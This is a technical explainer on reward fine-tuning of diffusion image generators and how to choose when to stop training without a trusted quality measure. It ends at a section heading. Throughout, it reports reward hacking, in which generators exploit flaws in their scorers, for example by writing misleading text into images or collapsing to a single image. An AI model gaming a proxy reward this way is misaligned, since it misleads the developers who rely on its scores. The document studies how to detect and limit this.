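# When to stop reward fine-tuning of a diffusion model, and which checkpoint to keep, without a gold signal

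## What reward fine-tuning does and why the training score cannot say when to stop

Reward fine-tuning is a second round of training for an image generator. Developers generate images with a trained text-to-image model, score each image with a reward model, and adjust the generator's weights to raise the scores. The reward model is a separate program that estimates how much people would like an image. The method can work well. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) found in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* that Stable Diffusion 1.4, a widely used open generator, drew "a raccoon washing dishes" faithfully less than half the time before this training and almost always after it.

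If training runs long enough, the scores keep rising while the images get worse, until the model produces near-copies of one picture or plain noise. Whoever runs the training has to stop before that happens or go back to an earlier checkpoint. Careful human judgement would settle which checkpoint is best, but few teams can pay for enough of it at every stage of every run.

### From noise to image

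A diffusion model makes a picture by removing noise. Sampling starts from an array of random numbers, x_T, drawn from a Gaussian distribution. A neural network estimates the noise in the array, a fixed rule uses that estimate to compute a slightly cleaner array, x_{T−1}, and the process repeats. After T rounds, the array is the finished image, x_0. Clark and colleagues use 50 rounds, as do most researchers in this area. The network learns to estimate noise during pretraining, when developers add a known amount of noise to a real picture and train the network to predict that noise by minimizing the squared error. Flow models, which are newer, also build the picture step by step, but they learn a direction from noise towards images instead of a noise estimate.

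The text prompt is the user's written description of the picture. A text encoder turns it into numbers that the network uses at every denoising step. The same prompt yields different images when the starting noise differs, and losing that variety is one of the early signs of trouble in reward fine-tuning.

One way to fine-tune the generator is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and trains only two thin matrices, A and B. A layer then computes W₀x + BAx instead of W₀x. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training. LoRA checkpoints are small files, so a developer can save one every few steps and choose among them after the run ends.

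### The reward models

Four scorers recur in this literature. The oldest is the LAION aesthetic predictor, which Schuhmann built to pick attractive pictures out of a huge web collection (*LAION-Aesthetics*, 2022). It predicts the answer to "How much do you like this image on a scale from 1 to 10?" The predictor is a linear function of the image's CLIP embedding and does not use the prompt. CLIP has one network for images and one for text, which map matching pictures and captions to nearby vectors. Schuhmann also tried more complex predictors, some with slightly lower error on the ratings, but he kept the linear one because the images it ranked highest looked better to him.

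The other three take the prompt as well as the image, and their makers trained them on comparisons. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, hired annotators to rank between four and nine images for each prompt. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, built a web application in which people generated images for their own purposes and clicked on the one they liked better. The scorer trained on those clicks is PickScore. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, paid 57 contractors to rank images from several generators along with real photographs, and called the resulting scorer HPSv2. All three training losses amount to the same rule: the scorer s should make

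P(image 1 preferred to image 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s₁ − s₂)))

agree with the recorded choices. Only differences between scores enter the rule, so a score has no absolute meaning.

| Scorer | Built on | Human judgements in its dataset | Accuracy, HPSv2 test set | Accuracy, ImageReward test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic predictor | CLIP ViT-L/14 | ratings of 176,000 generated images and 15,000 logos, plus a collection of 250,000 photographs | 76.8% | 57.4% |
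| ImageReward | BLIP | 136,892 compared pairs | 74.0% | 65.1% |
| PickScore | CLIP ViT-H/14 | 583,747 choices | 79.8% | 62.9% |
| HPSv2 | CLIP ViT-H/14 | 798,090 choices, 645,090 of them for training | 83.3% | 65.7% |
| One person against another | | | 78.1% | 65.3% |

Wu and colleagues measured accuracy as the share of image pairs that a scorer ranked as people did. They tuned HPSv2's training settings on their own test set, which slightly inflates its 83.3%. Three of the four scorers are built on CLIP, and the fourth, ImageReward, is built on BLIP, a different image-and-text model. This difference matters when one scorer is used to check another.

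On the ImageReward test set, where all the images come from Stable Diffusion, the best scorer is right about two times in three, and so is a single human annotator. Accuracy also depends heavily on the type of prompt. In *DPOK*, Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023) found that ImageReward agreed with human labels on 65% to 86% of pairs, with the lowest figure on complex prompts written by real users. These averages also include known biases. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore, compared with plain CLIP, often favours the prettier image, sometimes even when it matches the prompt less well. All of these figures describe images from ordinary generators, and nobody compiled a test set of images from a generator fine-tuned against the scorer for ten thousand updates.

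### How training raises the score

A reward model is a neural network, so its gradient gives the direction to change each pixel to raise the score. Reward backpropagation carries that gradient back through the denoising steps and into the generator's weights. Doing this through all 50 steps takes a lot of memory, and Clark and colleagues found that the gradients explode as the chain gets longer. Their method, DRaFT, works best when it backpropagates through only the last few steps, or even just one. ReFL, which Xu and colleagues introduced together with ImageReward, stops denoising at a random late step, has the network predict the finished image in a single jump, and scores the prediction. AlignProp, a third such method, trains a random subset of the steps.

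Policy-gradient fine-tuning does without the scorer's gradient. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, treat each denoising step as a decision. With the usual samplers every step adds a little random noise, so the probability that the model would take exactly that step is a Gaussian density that a program can compute exactly. Their algorithm, DDPO, generates a batch of images, scores them, and follows the gradient

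E[ Σ_t ∇ log p(x_{t−1} | x_t, prompt) · r(x_0, prompt) ],

where r is the reward after subtracting the running average for that prompt and dividing by its spread. Steps that led to an above-average image become more likely and steps that led to a poor one less likely. One round of DDPO scores 256 images and changes the weights four times: 256 reward queries and four update steps. DPOK belongs to the same family, as do the more recent GRPO methods, which compare each image with others from the same prompt. Since only the value of the reward enters, anything a computer can measure will serve, including the size of the image file. The price is speed. A gradient carries far more information than a single number, and reward backpropagation both reaches its best point and passes it in far fewer update steps.

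A simpler method applies the ordinary denoising loss to the model's own images, giving more weight to images with higher rewards. Black and colleagues tested this method, called reward-weighted regression, and found it clearly weaker than DDPO. Newer methods for diffusion and flow models have returned to reweighting the ordinary loss in more refined forms. The choice of method affects how quickly training goes too far, but the risk is common to all of them because they all push the generator towards whatever the scorer rates highly.

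### Proxy reward, gold signal, overoptimization

The proxy reward is the score that training maximizes. The gold signal is a trusted measure of what the developers want, such as plentiful, careful human judgement. Xu and colleagues call human evaluation the touchstone, but they built a reward model because labour costs make human evaluation hard to scale. Overoptimization, or reward hacking, happens when the proxy reward keeps rising while true quality falls.

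Black and colleagues rewarded images for being hard to compress, and the generator ended up producing high-frequency noise with no recognizable content. They also rewarded agreement between the prompt and a caption written by LLaVA, a model that describes pictures. When the prompts asked for a certain number of animals, the generator began to draw writing. One image showed eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas", and LLaVA took the count from the lettering and output six. Failures are less bizarre with human-preference scorers. When Clark and colleagues trained on the LAION predictor, the images improved at first and then converged on very similar high-scoring pictures. This narrowing is called mode collapse. The model produces nearly the same image whatever the prompt or the starting noise.

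A scorer that is roughly right at the start of training can become misleading later. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to changes in the model's outputs. Early on, they resemble outputs that people rated, and a high score goes with real quality. Strong optimization then moves the model towards outputs that were rare or absent in the scorer's training data, where surface features such as high contrast dominate the score.

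Random error in the scorer would be a much milder problem. Suppose the proxy equals true quality plus independent Gaussian noise. Then each extra point of proxy reward brings, on average, Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)) points of true quality. If the two variances are equal, that is half a point. Quality would rise more slowly than the proxy reward but would never fall, so the only reason to stop early would be to save money. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) set out this argument in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Quality did fall in their experiments, and they concluded that such noise was not the only cause.

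### Why a validation set gives no warning

Early stopping is an old machine learning technique for a different problem. A model in training may start to memorize its examples, so the developer sets some aside, measures the loss on them at intervals, and keeps the checkpoint from just before that loss starts to rise. Kirstain and colleagues used this approach for PickScore. They trained it for 4,000 steps, measured its accuracy every 100 steps on 500 human choices it had not trained on, and kept the best checkpoint. The procedure is sound because those 500 choices record what people preferred.

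The obvious counterpart in reward fine-tuning, tracking the reward on held-out prompts, does not help because the same flawed scorer is used on them. Black and colleagues trained a generator on the names of 45 common animals with the LAION predictor as reward, and tracked the score on 38 other animals and 50 everyday objects such as toasters and chairs. The reward rose almost as much for the new animals and somewhat less for the objects. The generator had learned something general about raising the LAION predictor's score, and that carries over to new prompts whether it reflects better pictures or an exploited flaw. Lambert, in course slides on reinforcement learning from human feedback, attributes the same problem in language models to the measurement rather than a failure of generalization. Training reward keeps climbing while evaluations on real tasks peak and decline.

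Here, "early stopping" means ending training while the proxy reward is still rising, or keeping a checkpoint from that period. The aim is a checkpoint from the stopping window, the stretch of training in which the images are better than the base model's and have not yet begun to degrade.

Confusingly, the same literature also uses this phrase and similar ones for techniques that select denoising steps within a single image and do not pick a checkpoint. *Deep Reward Supervisions for Tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2024) refers to an "early stop timestep" and to the early stop design of ReFL, meaning that the denoising loop ends before its last step to save computation. *Do Less, Achieve More* (Yan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that "dynamically terminates training" once reward gains level off, but its start and end points are denoising steps.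 The method skips the chaotic early steps and the settled late ones, and trains on those in between.

### The shape of the decline

The best-known measurement of overoptimization comes from language models. To avoid the cost of human judges, Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold signal. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained a language model against each proxy by reinforcement learning and recorded the proxy and gold scores during training.

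They plotted the results against distance from the original model, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the trained model's outputs, of the logarithm of how much more probable the output is under the trained model than under the original. It is zero at the start and its unit is the nat. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold reward followed

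R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where α and β are constants fitted to each experiment and the logarithm is natural. The α term is the gain from moving in a useful direction, and the β term is a loss that grows a little faster than the distance. To find the peak, set the derivative to zero:

R′(d) = α − β log d − β = 0, so d* = exp(α/β − 1).

Putting d* back into the formula gives a peak height of R(d*) = βd*.

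With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gain peaks at about 1.36 when d* = e ≈ 2.72, a KL divergence of about 7.4 nats. By d = 5 it has dropped to 0.98, slightly less than at d = 1. At d = e² ≈ 7.39 the gain is zero, so the model is no better than it was before fine-tuning. The proxy reward doesn't reveal this peak and decline, because in these experiments it eventually grew roughly in proportion to d.

The formula also gives the loss from missing the peak. At r times the best distance, the share of the best gain that remains is r(1 − log r), whatever α and β are. Stopping at half the distance keeps 85% of the gain, and going to twice the distance keeps 61%. In Gao and colleagues' runs without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, and about the same percentages apply to stopping at half or twice the ideal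 step. When the peak is uncertain, stopping too early is therefore the smaller mistake. The formula implies an infinitely steep rise at very small distances, and Gao and colleagues warn that it probably fails there.

The formula cannot locate the peak of a new run. The peak's position depends exponentially on α/β, so lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 with α fixed moves it from 7.4 nats to about 20. Both constants come from fitting the gold reward, so a developer who could fit the curve would already have the measurements needed to choose a checkpoint without it. Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, later found that the curve also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, but they too needed a stand-in for the gold signal, and used GPT-4's verdicts.

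*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) comes closest to a rule that a developer could apply in advance. In its mathematical model, the KL divergence at which training stops being useful grows with log(pM), where M is the number of human comparisons behind the proxy and p is the fraction of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. Ten times as many comparisons would raise this limit by about 2.3 nats. The predicted dependence on data closely fitted results from language models scored by a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters. But the rule requires p, and no one knows its value for the prompts people type into an image generator.

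## How many steps each method takes before image quality falls

No formula can predict when image quality will peak in a new run, so developers rely on results from earlier runs. Published step counts vary widely. In one group's experiments, ReFL had overoptimized after 14 updates, while another group ran it for 10,000. Differences in reward, prompts and learning rate probably explain much of the variation, and some of it comes from counting steps in different units.

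### Updates, images and epochs

Researchers state the length of a run in update steps, reward queries or epochs. Batch size links the first two. Clark and colleagues trained DRaFT on animal names for 2,000 updates with four images per update, or 8,000 images. Their long runs used 16 images per update for 10,000 updates, or 160,000 images. DDPO makes four updates per round of 256 images, so 25,000 reward queries amount to about 98 rounds, or 390 updates.

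Large computing budgets change these ratios. In *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024) used 128 GPUs at Pinterest to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 2 on 1.5 million prompts. Each round of their policy-gradient method scores 2,048 images and makes five updates, so a thousand rounds use about two million images.

An epoch usually means one pass through the training data, but in reward fine-tuning it can be any number of updates the programmer chooses. AlignProp's best-known timings are in epochs, and *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) gives neither the batch size nor the number of updates per epoch. The text puts the end of aesthetic training at the seventh epoch, and the comparison figures show images after 2, 8 and 14 updates. An epoch may therefore be two updates,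 which would place those images at the ends of epochs 1, 4 and 7, but other readings are possible. If an epoch were one pass through the 50 animal prompts in batches of four, it would hold 13 updates and the seventh would end at update 91.

The word "step" can be just as ambiguous. *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF* (Sheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports a DDPO run that broke down at step 1,476. Each round scores 168 images and makes two updates, but the paper doesn't specify whether a step is a round or an update. The run therefore used about 248,000 images if a step is a round, or about 124,000 if it is an update.

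The table below uses the two-update reading of an AlignProp epoch.

| Run | Reward | Prompts | Learning rate | Updates | Images scored | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignProp at full depth, Prabhudesai and colleagues | not stated | not stated | 0.001 | 2 epochs, perhaps 4 updates | not stated | same image for every prompt |
| AlignProp at random depth, Prabhudesai and colleagues | LAION | 50 animals | 0.001 | 7 epochs, perhaps 14 updates | not stated | stopped to keep images matching prompts |
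| ReFL, Prabhudesai and colleagues | not stated | not stated | 0.001 | 14 | not stated | visible overoptimization |
| DRaFT, short runs, Clark and colleagues | LAION | 45 animals | 0.0004 | 2,000 | 8,000 | near-identical images by the end |
| DRaFT, long runs, Clark and colleagues | HPSv2 or PickScore | large prompt sets | 0.0002, falling to 0.00002 | 10,000 | 160,000 | less variety and realism |
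| DRaFT-LV, Zhang and colleagues | ImageReward | 1.5 million | 0.00005 | about 4,000 | about 1.5 million | reward levelled off |
| DDPO, Black and colleagues | ImageReward | 4 | 0.0003 | about 390 | 25,000 | LAION score fell for one prompt |
| DDPO, Sheng and colleagues | PickScore | animal names | 0.0006 | 1,476 or 2,952 | 124,000 or 248,000 | reward itself collapsed |
| Policy gradient, Zhang and colleagues | ImageReward | 1.5 million | 0.000002 | about 5,000 | about 2 million | reward levelled off |

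The counts in the table mark different events. Some mark a loss of variety, others a poorer match to the prompt or a drop in a second score, and these need not begin at the same step. Several counts are only upper limits on when the damage began. Clark and colleagues' animal pictures, for example, had converged by the end of a 2,000-update run but had begun to converge earlier. In the two runs where the reward levelled off, the count marks when the proxy reward stopped improving, which is no evidence of when true quality peaked.

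### Fourteen updates and ten thousand

AlignProp's first version failed faster than any other entry in the table. It passed the reward gradient back through all 50 denoising steps, and within two epochs the model produced the same image for every prompt. Prabhudesai and colleagues then passed the gradient back through only the last K steps, choosing K uniformly at random between 0 and 50 for each update. The last denoising step therefore contributes to the gradient in nearly every update, the 25th from the end in about half, and the first in about one in fifty.

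The scheme rarely sends the gradient back to the early denoising steps, which mostly determine what the picture shows. Prabhudesai and colleagues found this by switching off the trained LoRA weights for ten steps at a time, which also showed that the late steps mostly determine fine detail. With fewer gradient updates from the early steps, fine-tuning is less likely to replace every subject with the same composition.

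Random depth delayed the problem but did not remove it. Prabhudesai and colleagues still stopped at the seventh epoch for the aesthetic reward. They explain that such scorers ignore the prompt and are trained on relatively small datasets, so images drift away from the text once the score passes a certain level. Their figures at 14 updates also show ReFL overoptimizing, while DDPO's images barely differed from the base model's in the early stages.

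The same paper nevertheless reports scores after 100 epochs, more than fourteen times as long as its own stopping rule for this reward allows. By then the LAION score had risen from 5.73 to 8.94 on the training animals and from 5.64 to 8.71 on unseen animals. The table of scores treats higher as better and does not mention any loss of prompt match. In an experiment on mixing the weights of two fine-tuned models, the aesthetic model scored only 7.13, which would fit a run that ended much earlier and suggests that the stopping rule and the table describe different checkpoints. The 8.94 is best read as a measure of how far the method can raise the score, since the paper gives no reason to think that the images at that score were better than those at epoch 7.

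Clark and colleagues trained for much longer. Their short runs on the LAION predictor showed mode collapse, as one would expect from AlignProp's warning. Their long runs on HPSv2 and PickScore used thousands of varied prompts, and after 10,000 updates the models still produced recognizably different images. However, Clark and colleagues describe their uncurated samples as overfit to the rewards, with less diversity and photorealism. The long runs are therefore evidence against a sudden collapse, but they do not prove that the stopping window lasts for 10,000 updates.

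A count of 10,000 also exaggerates how hard these runs pushed. Adam, the type of optimizer in both projects, moves each weight by very roughly the learning rate in each update, so adding up the learning rates gives a crude measure of how far the weights could travel. In the long DRaFT runs the rate stayed at 0.0002 for 100 updates and then fell as 10/√step, down to a tenth of its starting value. The sum is

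0.0002 × (100 + Σ 10/√s) ≈ 0.0002 × 1,900 = 0.38,

where s runs from 101 to 10,000. The short runs, at a constant 0.0004, reach 2,000 × 0.0004 = 0.8. By this measure the run with five times as many updates had less than half the potential movement. The two groups of runs also differ in batch size and in the size of their LoRA matrices, so the comparison is only rough, but it shows how little a bare step count reveals.

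Learning rate doesn't fully explain the difference in step counts. Learning rate multiplied by the number of updates is 0.014 for AlignProp (14 updates at 0.001), less than a fiftieth of the figure for the short DRaFT runs. Either AlignProp's updates were much more effective, perhaps because of larger batches and deeper gradients, or the DRaFT images had begun to deteriorate long before update 2,000, or both.

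The number of updates before image quality falls doesn't depend on the method alone, and ReFL is the clearest example. In one codebase, it had overoptimized by update 14. Clark and colleagues ran it in another codebase with the same settings as DRaFT, and it was still usable as a baseline after 10,000 updates on HPSv2. Its final score of 0.3427 was close to that of the single-step version of DRaFT.

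### Why exact gradients get there sooner

If the proxy reward is r = q + e, where q is true quality and e is the scorer's error, then its gradient with respect to the image is ∇r = ∇q + ∇e. Reward backpropagation follows this sum, so where ∇e is large, the update raises e whether or not the image improves.

Policy-gradient training also raises q + e. Averaged over enough images, it and full-depth backpropagation estimate the slope of the same quantity, the mean proxy reward. They differ in how much noise each estimate contains, and a toy case shows the size of the difference. Let the generator output x = θ + σz, where θ is a list of d adjustable numbers and z is standard Gaussian noise, and let the reward be linear, r = a·x. Backpropagation gives the exact gradient, a, from a single sample. The policy-gradient estimate from one sample, after subtracting the mean reward, is

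g = (a·z) z.

Its average is also a, but its average squared length is (d + 2)|a|², so the noise has d + 1 times the squared length of the signal. With a thousand adjustable numbers, averaging about a thousand samples reduces the noise to the size of the signal.

The measured speeds differ in the same direction for real generators, even though they are not linear. Clark and colleagues found that DRaFT raised the LAION score more than 200 times faster than DDPO. Prabhudesai and colleagues found that AlignProp used 25 times fewer images than DDPO. AlignProp reached an HPSv2 score of 2.8 in 48 minutes on four GPUs, while DDPO took about 23 hours. A developer who looks at samples once an hour could easily miss the point in such a run when the images are best.

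Low noise does not fully explain collapse. Clark and colleagues tried to make the LAION predictor's scores less consistent by applying dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Even at a dropout rate of 0.95, the images lost their variety.

The reason may lie in where training is heading. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, start from a common form of the training objective, which adds a penalty, weighted by β, for departing from the base model. The ideal solution for a prompt c gives each image x the probability

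π*(x | c) = π_ref(x | c) · exp(r(x, c)/β) / Z(c),

where π_ref is the base model and Z(c) makes the probabilities sum to one. Take two images that the base model produces equally often, with rewards that differ by 0.1. At β = 0.1 the better-scoring one becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other. At β = 0.01 it becomes about 22,000 times as likely. As β shrinks to zero, only the single highest-scoring image remains, and training without any penalty corresponds to β = 0.

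Even a perfect scorer of single images would lead to one image per prompt if training ran to the end. The result is worse with the LAION predictor because its reward r does not depend on the prompt c. The same image therefore scores highest for all 45 animals, and training to the end would produce only that image, provided that the base model has some chance of producing it for each prompt. This fits both the near-identical DRaFT animals and AlignProp's early stop.

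Policy-gradient training also reduces variety. Liu and colleagues plotted the spread of a model's images during GRPO training and found that it shrank steadily from the start. They point out that such training learns only from images the current model generates. Once a type of picture stops appearing, no gradient remains to bring it back. Variety may therefore never hold steady during training, and a checkpoint from the middle of the stopping window may already have lost some of it.

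### How far back the gradient goes

Backpropagating through more steps can also make gradients explode. The gradient for a weight at an early denoising step includes the product of the derivatives of all the later steps with respect to their inputs. If each step stretched a small change by 10%, the gradient from the first of 50 steps would pass through 49 such factors and grow about 107-fold. With ten steps, it would grow only 2.4-fold. This explains the exploding gradients that Clark and colleagues saw as they raised K, the number of steps in the backward pass.

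They also trained with several values of K on HPSv2, for 10,000 updates each:

| K, denoising steps in the backward pass | Average HPSv2 score |
|---|---|
| none (base model) | 0.2695 |
| 1 | 0.3467 |
| 5 | 0.3500 |
| 10 | 0.3431 |
| 30 | 0.3116 |
| 50 | 0.3033 |

Backpropagating through more than ten steps lowered the final reward, and Clark and colleagues saw the same pattern with the LAION predictor. When K, the number of steps backpropagated through, was above 30, the gradient was nearly at right angles to the one from the last step alone. Clipping, which shrinks any gradient longer than a set limit, helped at K = 50, where a limit of 0.001 worked much better than 1,000, but at K = 1 the limit hardly mattered.

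These are proxy scores, so the table shows how efficiently each depth raised HPSv2 but cannot be used to rank the images. It also shows that full depth does not always cause immediate collapse. Full depth led to a single repeated image within two epochs in AlignProp, but to slow learning over 10,000 updates in DRaFT. Clark and colleagues clipped their gradients and started with a learning rate one-fifth of AlignProp's, which may explain the difference.

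The two projects also report conflicting results for shallow gradients. After 100 epochs on HPSv2, Prabhudesai and colleagues obtained 2.91 with K = 1, 3.14 with K = 10 and 3.30 with random depth. Their scale appears to be ten times Clark and colleagues', since their base model scores 2.74. The single-step gradient was the weakest of their three settings but is among the strongest in Clark and colleagues' table. Nobody has reconciled these results, so a rule linking depth to training speed would not transfer safely from one codebase to the other.

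Fine-tuning with a shallow gradient also affects earlier denoising steps, because every step uses the same weights. Clark and colleagues found that a model trained only through the last step had to use its new weights for at least 10 to 20 denoising steps before the images changed substantially. A shallow gradient can therefore still lead to collapse on animal prompts.

### How long policy-gradient runs last

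Black and colleagues give the most specific timing for DDPO. They trained one LoRA model on four prompts with ImageReward and tracked the LAION score as a check. For "four wolves in the park", the LAION score began to fall within 25,000 reward queries. They judged the overoptimization not "severe or unreasonably fast", and sample images at 20,000 queries, or about 310 updates, still looked good. They did not point out a similar drop for the other three prompts. The right time to stop therefore appears to depend on the prompt even within one model, so a checkpoint can be too late for the wolves prompt but still fine for the green rabbit prompt.

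The evidence is thin because it comes from one prompt and a second scorer with its own flaws. Black and colleagues picked the checkpoints by eye for the sample images in their main experiments.

Sheng and colleagues ran DDPO with PickScore for much longer. They recorded results every 200 steps with two samplers, one that adds random noise at each denoising step, as in training, and a deterministic one, the kind people usually use after training. Image quality peaked around steps 1,200 and 1,400, but the reward had collapsed by step 1,476. Between steps 1,400 and 1,476, the PickScore gap between the two samplers grew from 0.09 to 0.91, with the deterministic sampler scoring lower.

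This failure differed from the one that early stopping mainly guards against, because the proxy reward also fell and anyone watching it would have noticed. It is still a good reason to save checkpoints often, since a run that saved only every 500 steps would have had no checkpoint between step 1,000 and the collapse.

Image quality can also fall much earlier, for reasons that have little to do with the scorer. Stable Diffusion normally uses classifier-free guidance, which combines two noise estimates at each denoising step, one made with the prompt and one without it. In tests of reward-weighted regression, Black and colleagues found that results deteriorated rapidly after the first round if they trained only the estimate made with the prompt. They suspected that each update upset the balance between the two estimates, and training on the combined estimate solved the problem. A model that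 gets worse almost at once may therefore have a training fault that choosing an earlier checkpoint would only hide.

Zhang and colleagues at Pinterest found that the reward from their policy-gradient method levelled off after about 1,000 rounds, while DRaFT-LV, which backpropagates the reward, took about 4,000 updates on the same prompts. They presented this as evidence against the common belief that reinforcement learning converges slowly. However, each of their rounds used more images, because memory limits kept DRaFT-LV to 384 images per update. In total, their method used about 2.0 million images and DRaFT-LV about 1.5 million, though their method still finished sooner, in 8.4 hours against 12.1. At similar batch sizes, reward backpropagation needs far fewer updates than policy gradients, but this can reverse when policy gradients get much larger batches.

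### Does access to the gradient make hacking worse?

If a method's image quality falls after fewer steps but its images are just as good before then, the developer only has to stop earlier. But Zhang and colleagues hypothesize that ReFL and DRaFT are more prone to reward hacking because they have direct access to the scorer's gradient. If they are right, images from these methods could be worse than images from policy-gradient training at the same proxy reward, and no choice of stopping point would make them as good.

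Their results offer some support. ReFL raised the average ImageReward score from 0.17 to 1.29, compared with 0.85 for their own policy-gradient method, but its images developed excessive detail and high-frequency noise. Human raters ranked ReFL fourth of the five fine-tuning methods. The comparison with DRaFT-LV is more informative because its proxy score, 0.82, was close to the policy-gradient method's. Raters preferred the policy-gradient images, and on prompts written by real users, DRaFT-LV's LAION score had fallen below the base model's.

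The experiment can't isolate the gradient as the cause. Zhang and colleagues' method also trains on real pictures with the ordinary denoising loss, which keeps the model closer to its original behaviour. DRaFT-LV didn't use this loss. When Zhang and colleagues removed it from their method, the images became grainy and less realistic after the same number of rounds. The two methods' learning rates also differed by a factor of 25, although DRaFT-LV trained LoRA matrices, which usually need a higher rate.

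RAFT also counts against the hypothesis. It generates images, keeps the highest-scoring one in every 24, and trains on those with the ordinary denoising loss. It never uses the scorer's gradient, yet it diverged after 5.5 hours and raters ranked it last. Zhang and colleagues blame the shrinking variety of the images it trained on. Their evidence is good enough to expect image quality to fall sooner with reward backpropagation than with policy gradients, but it doesn't show whether the best checkpoint is also worse.

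Reward backpropagation can collapse within a few steps, but it doesn't always. AlignProp collapsed that quickly at full depth, and ReFL came close to collapse by update 14 in the same experiments. Aesthetic training on a short list of animals is also risky, because the prompts are few and the score doesn't depend on them. But DRaFT and ReFL both ran for 10,000 updates on varied prompts with a scorer that takes the prompt as input, and the damage there was a gradual loss of variety and realism. Because quality could fall on either timescale, a developer with a new combination of reward and prompts should save checkpoints often during the first few dozen updates and keep saving them after that.

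### Newer flow models

Most of these timings come from Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2. More recent work uses flow models such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX.1-dev, usually with GRPO methods. *GRPO-Guard* examines two of these methods, Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO, in runs with a learning rate of 0.0003 and no penalty for diverging from the base model. Its supplement describes the period when the proxy and true quality rise together as typically short but doesn't give its length in updates.

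The supplement identifies a reason why these runs can go wrong quickly. DDPO and GRPO both limit how far the objective rewards changing the probability of each denoising step. If a step led to an above-average image, the objective stops rewarding further increases once the ratio of new to old probability exceeds 1 + ε. If it led to a poor image, the objective stops rewarding further decreases once the ratio falls below 1 − ε. In these runs, ε was only 0.0001. In Flow-GRPO, a bias in the ratios kept the upper limit from taking effect at any denoising step, so nothing restrained the updates towards high-scoring images. Correcting the bias made both limits take effect about equally often, and people clearly preferred the resulting images in 100 side-by-side comparisons on each of two tasks.

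Those two tasks used rewards for placing the right objects and for rendering text correctly. Neither reward measures how good the picture looks, which is what deteriorated. The damaged models produced bare, uniform layouts in the early denoising steps and left noise and artefacts in the late ones. Reward hacking was relatively minor with PickScore, which responds to how the picture looks. This pattern mirrors the LAION predictor's effect on prompt match. Qualities that the reward doesn't measure tend to deteriorate first, so what the reward measures may predict the number of steps before image quality falls better than the choice of algorithm does.

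Sheng and colleagues fine-tuned FLUX.1 with another GRPO variant, MixGRPO, for 300 updates (25 rounds of 12) and reported no collapse. They trained on four equally weighted human-preference scorers with a learning rate of 0.00001, a thirtieth of the rate in the Flow-GRPO runs. Both scores they used to judge the result were also training rewards, so the run could have passed its best point without either score falling.

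## Stopping at a preset number of steps or a preset reward

The two simplest rules stop training after a preset number of updates, or at the first checkpoint whose proxy reward reaches a preset level. Both take little extra computation because the training program already counts updates and computes rewards. Choosing the number or level is harder because it requires some judgement of image quality before the run begins.

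### Setting a step budget

Developers can set a step budget using a pilot run. They train until the images are plainly bad, find the best saved checkpoints, and stop later runs well before the step where the pilot's images began to fail. AlignProp's stop at the seventh epoch is a budget of this general kind.

*ReDiF* (Tighkhorshid, Dehghanian and Rabiee, 2025) uses as its reward the similarity between images from a fast generator, which takes few denoising steps, and images from a slower one. This reward kept rising after image quality had levelled off, so they set the training length with the Fréchet Inception distance (FID) instead. FID compares the statistics of image features in generated images with those in a reference set, and lower is better. The main run took 400 updates and 3,200 images. FID suits a project that tries to reproduce existing images. Developers who want images that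 people like better than the base model's rarely have a reference set of them, so they have to judge the pilot by eye.

Other published step counts, such as the 2,000 and 10,000 updates that Clark and colleagues used, have no stated link to image quality. Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, ran every method for 300 iterations and compared the rewards. They warn that some rewards can lead to reward hacking very early in training and recommend early stopping as a safeguard.

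The safety margin depends on how much runs vary, which they do even with identical settings. In *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with RAM, a recent method that reweights the ordinary training loss by reward. In one configuration, three runs that differed only in their random seed took 160, 100 and 210 steps to reach the same reward. If the slowest had been the pilot, the fastest would have reached that reward in less than half the expected number of steps. Stopping at half the pilot's best step allows for roughly that much variation. If the pilot is typical, Gao and colleagues' formula for language models suggests that stopping this early still keeps about 85% of the possible gain.

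### Why a budget does not carry over

A preset number of steps applies only to the settings used in the pilot run. Halving the learning rate roughly doubles the number of updates needed to move the weights the same distance. A larger batch averages out more noise, so each update raises the reward more reliably.

LoRA rank, the inner dimension of the matrices A and B, also matters because the usual implementation multiplies the product BA by a scaling constant divided by the rank. Passaro and colleagues used a constant of 64 and a rank of 32, for a factor of 2. With the same constant, a rank of 8 would raise the factor to 8, so the same change in A and B would affect the images differently.

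The timing also depends on the reward and the prompts. RAM took 143 steps on average to reach 0.95 on GenEval, which checks whether an image contains the objects and arrangement described in the prompt, but 67 steps to reach 0.96 on a text-rendering reward. The penalty for departing from the base model was the same in both cases, and the base model's scores were similar, at 0.63 on GenEval and 0.59 on text rendering. Liang and colleagues found that adding a human-preference reward to GenEval delayed reward hacking. Any of these changes calls for a new pilot.

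### How often to save

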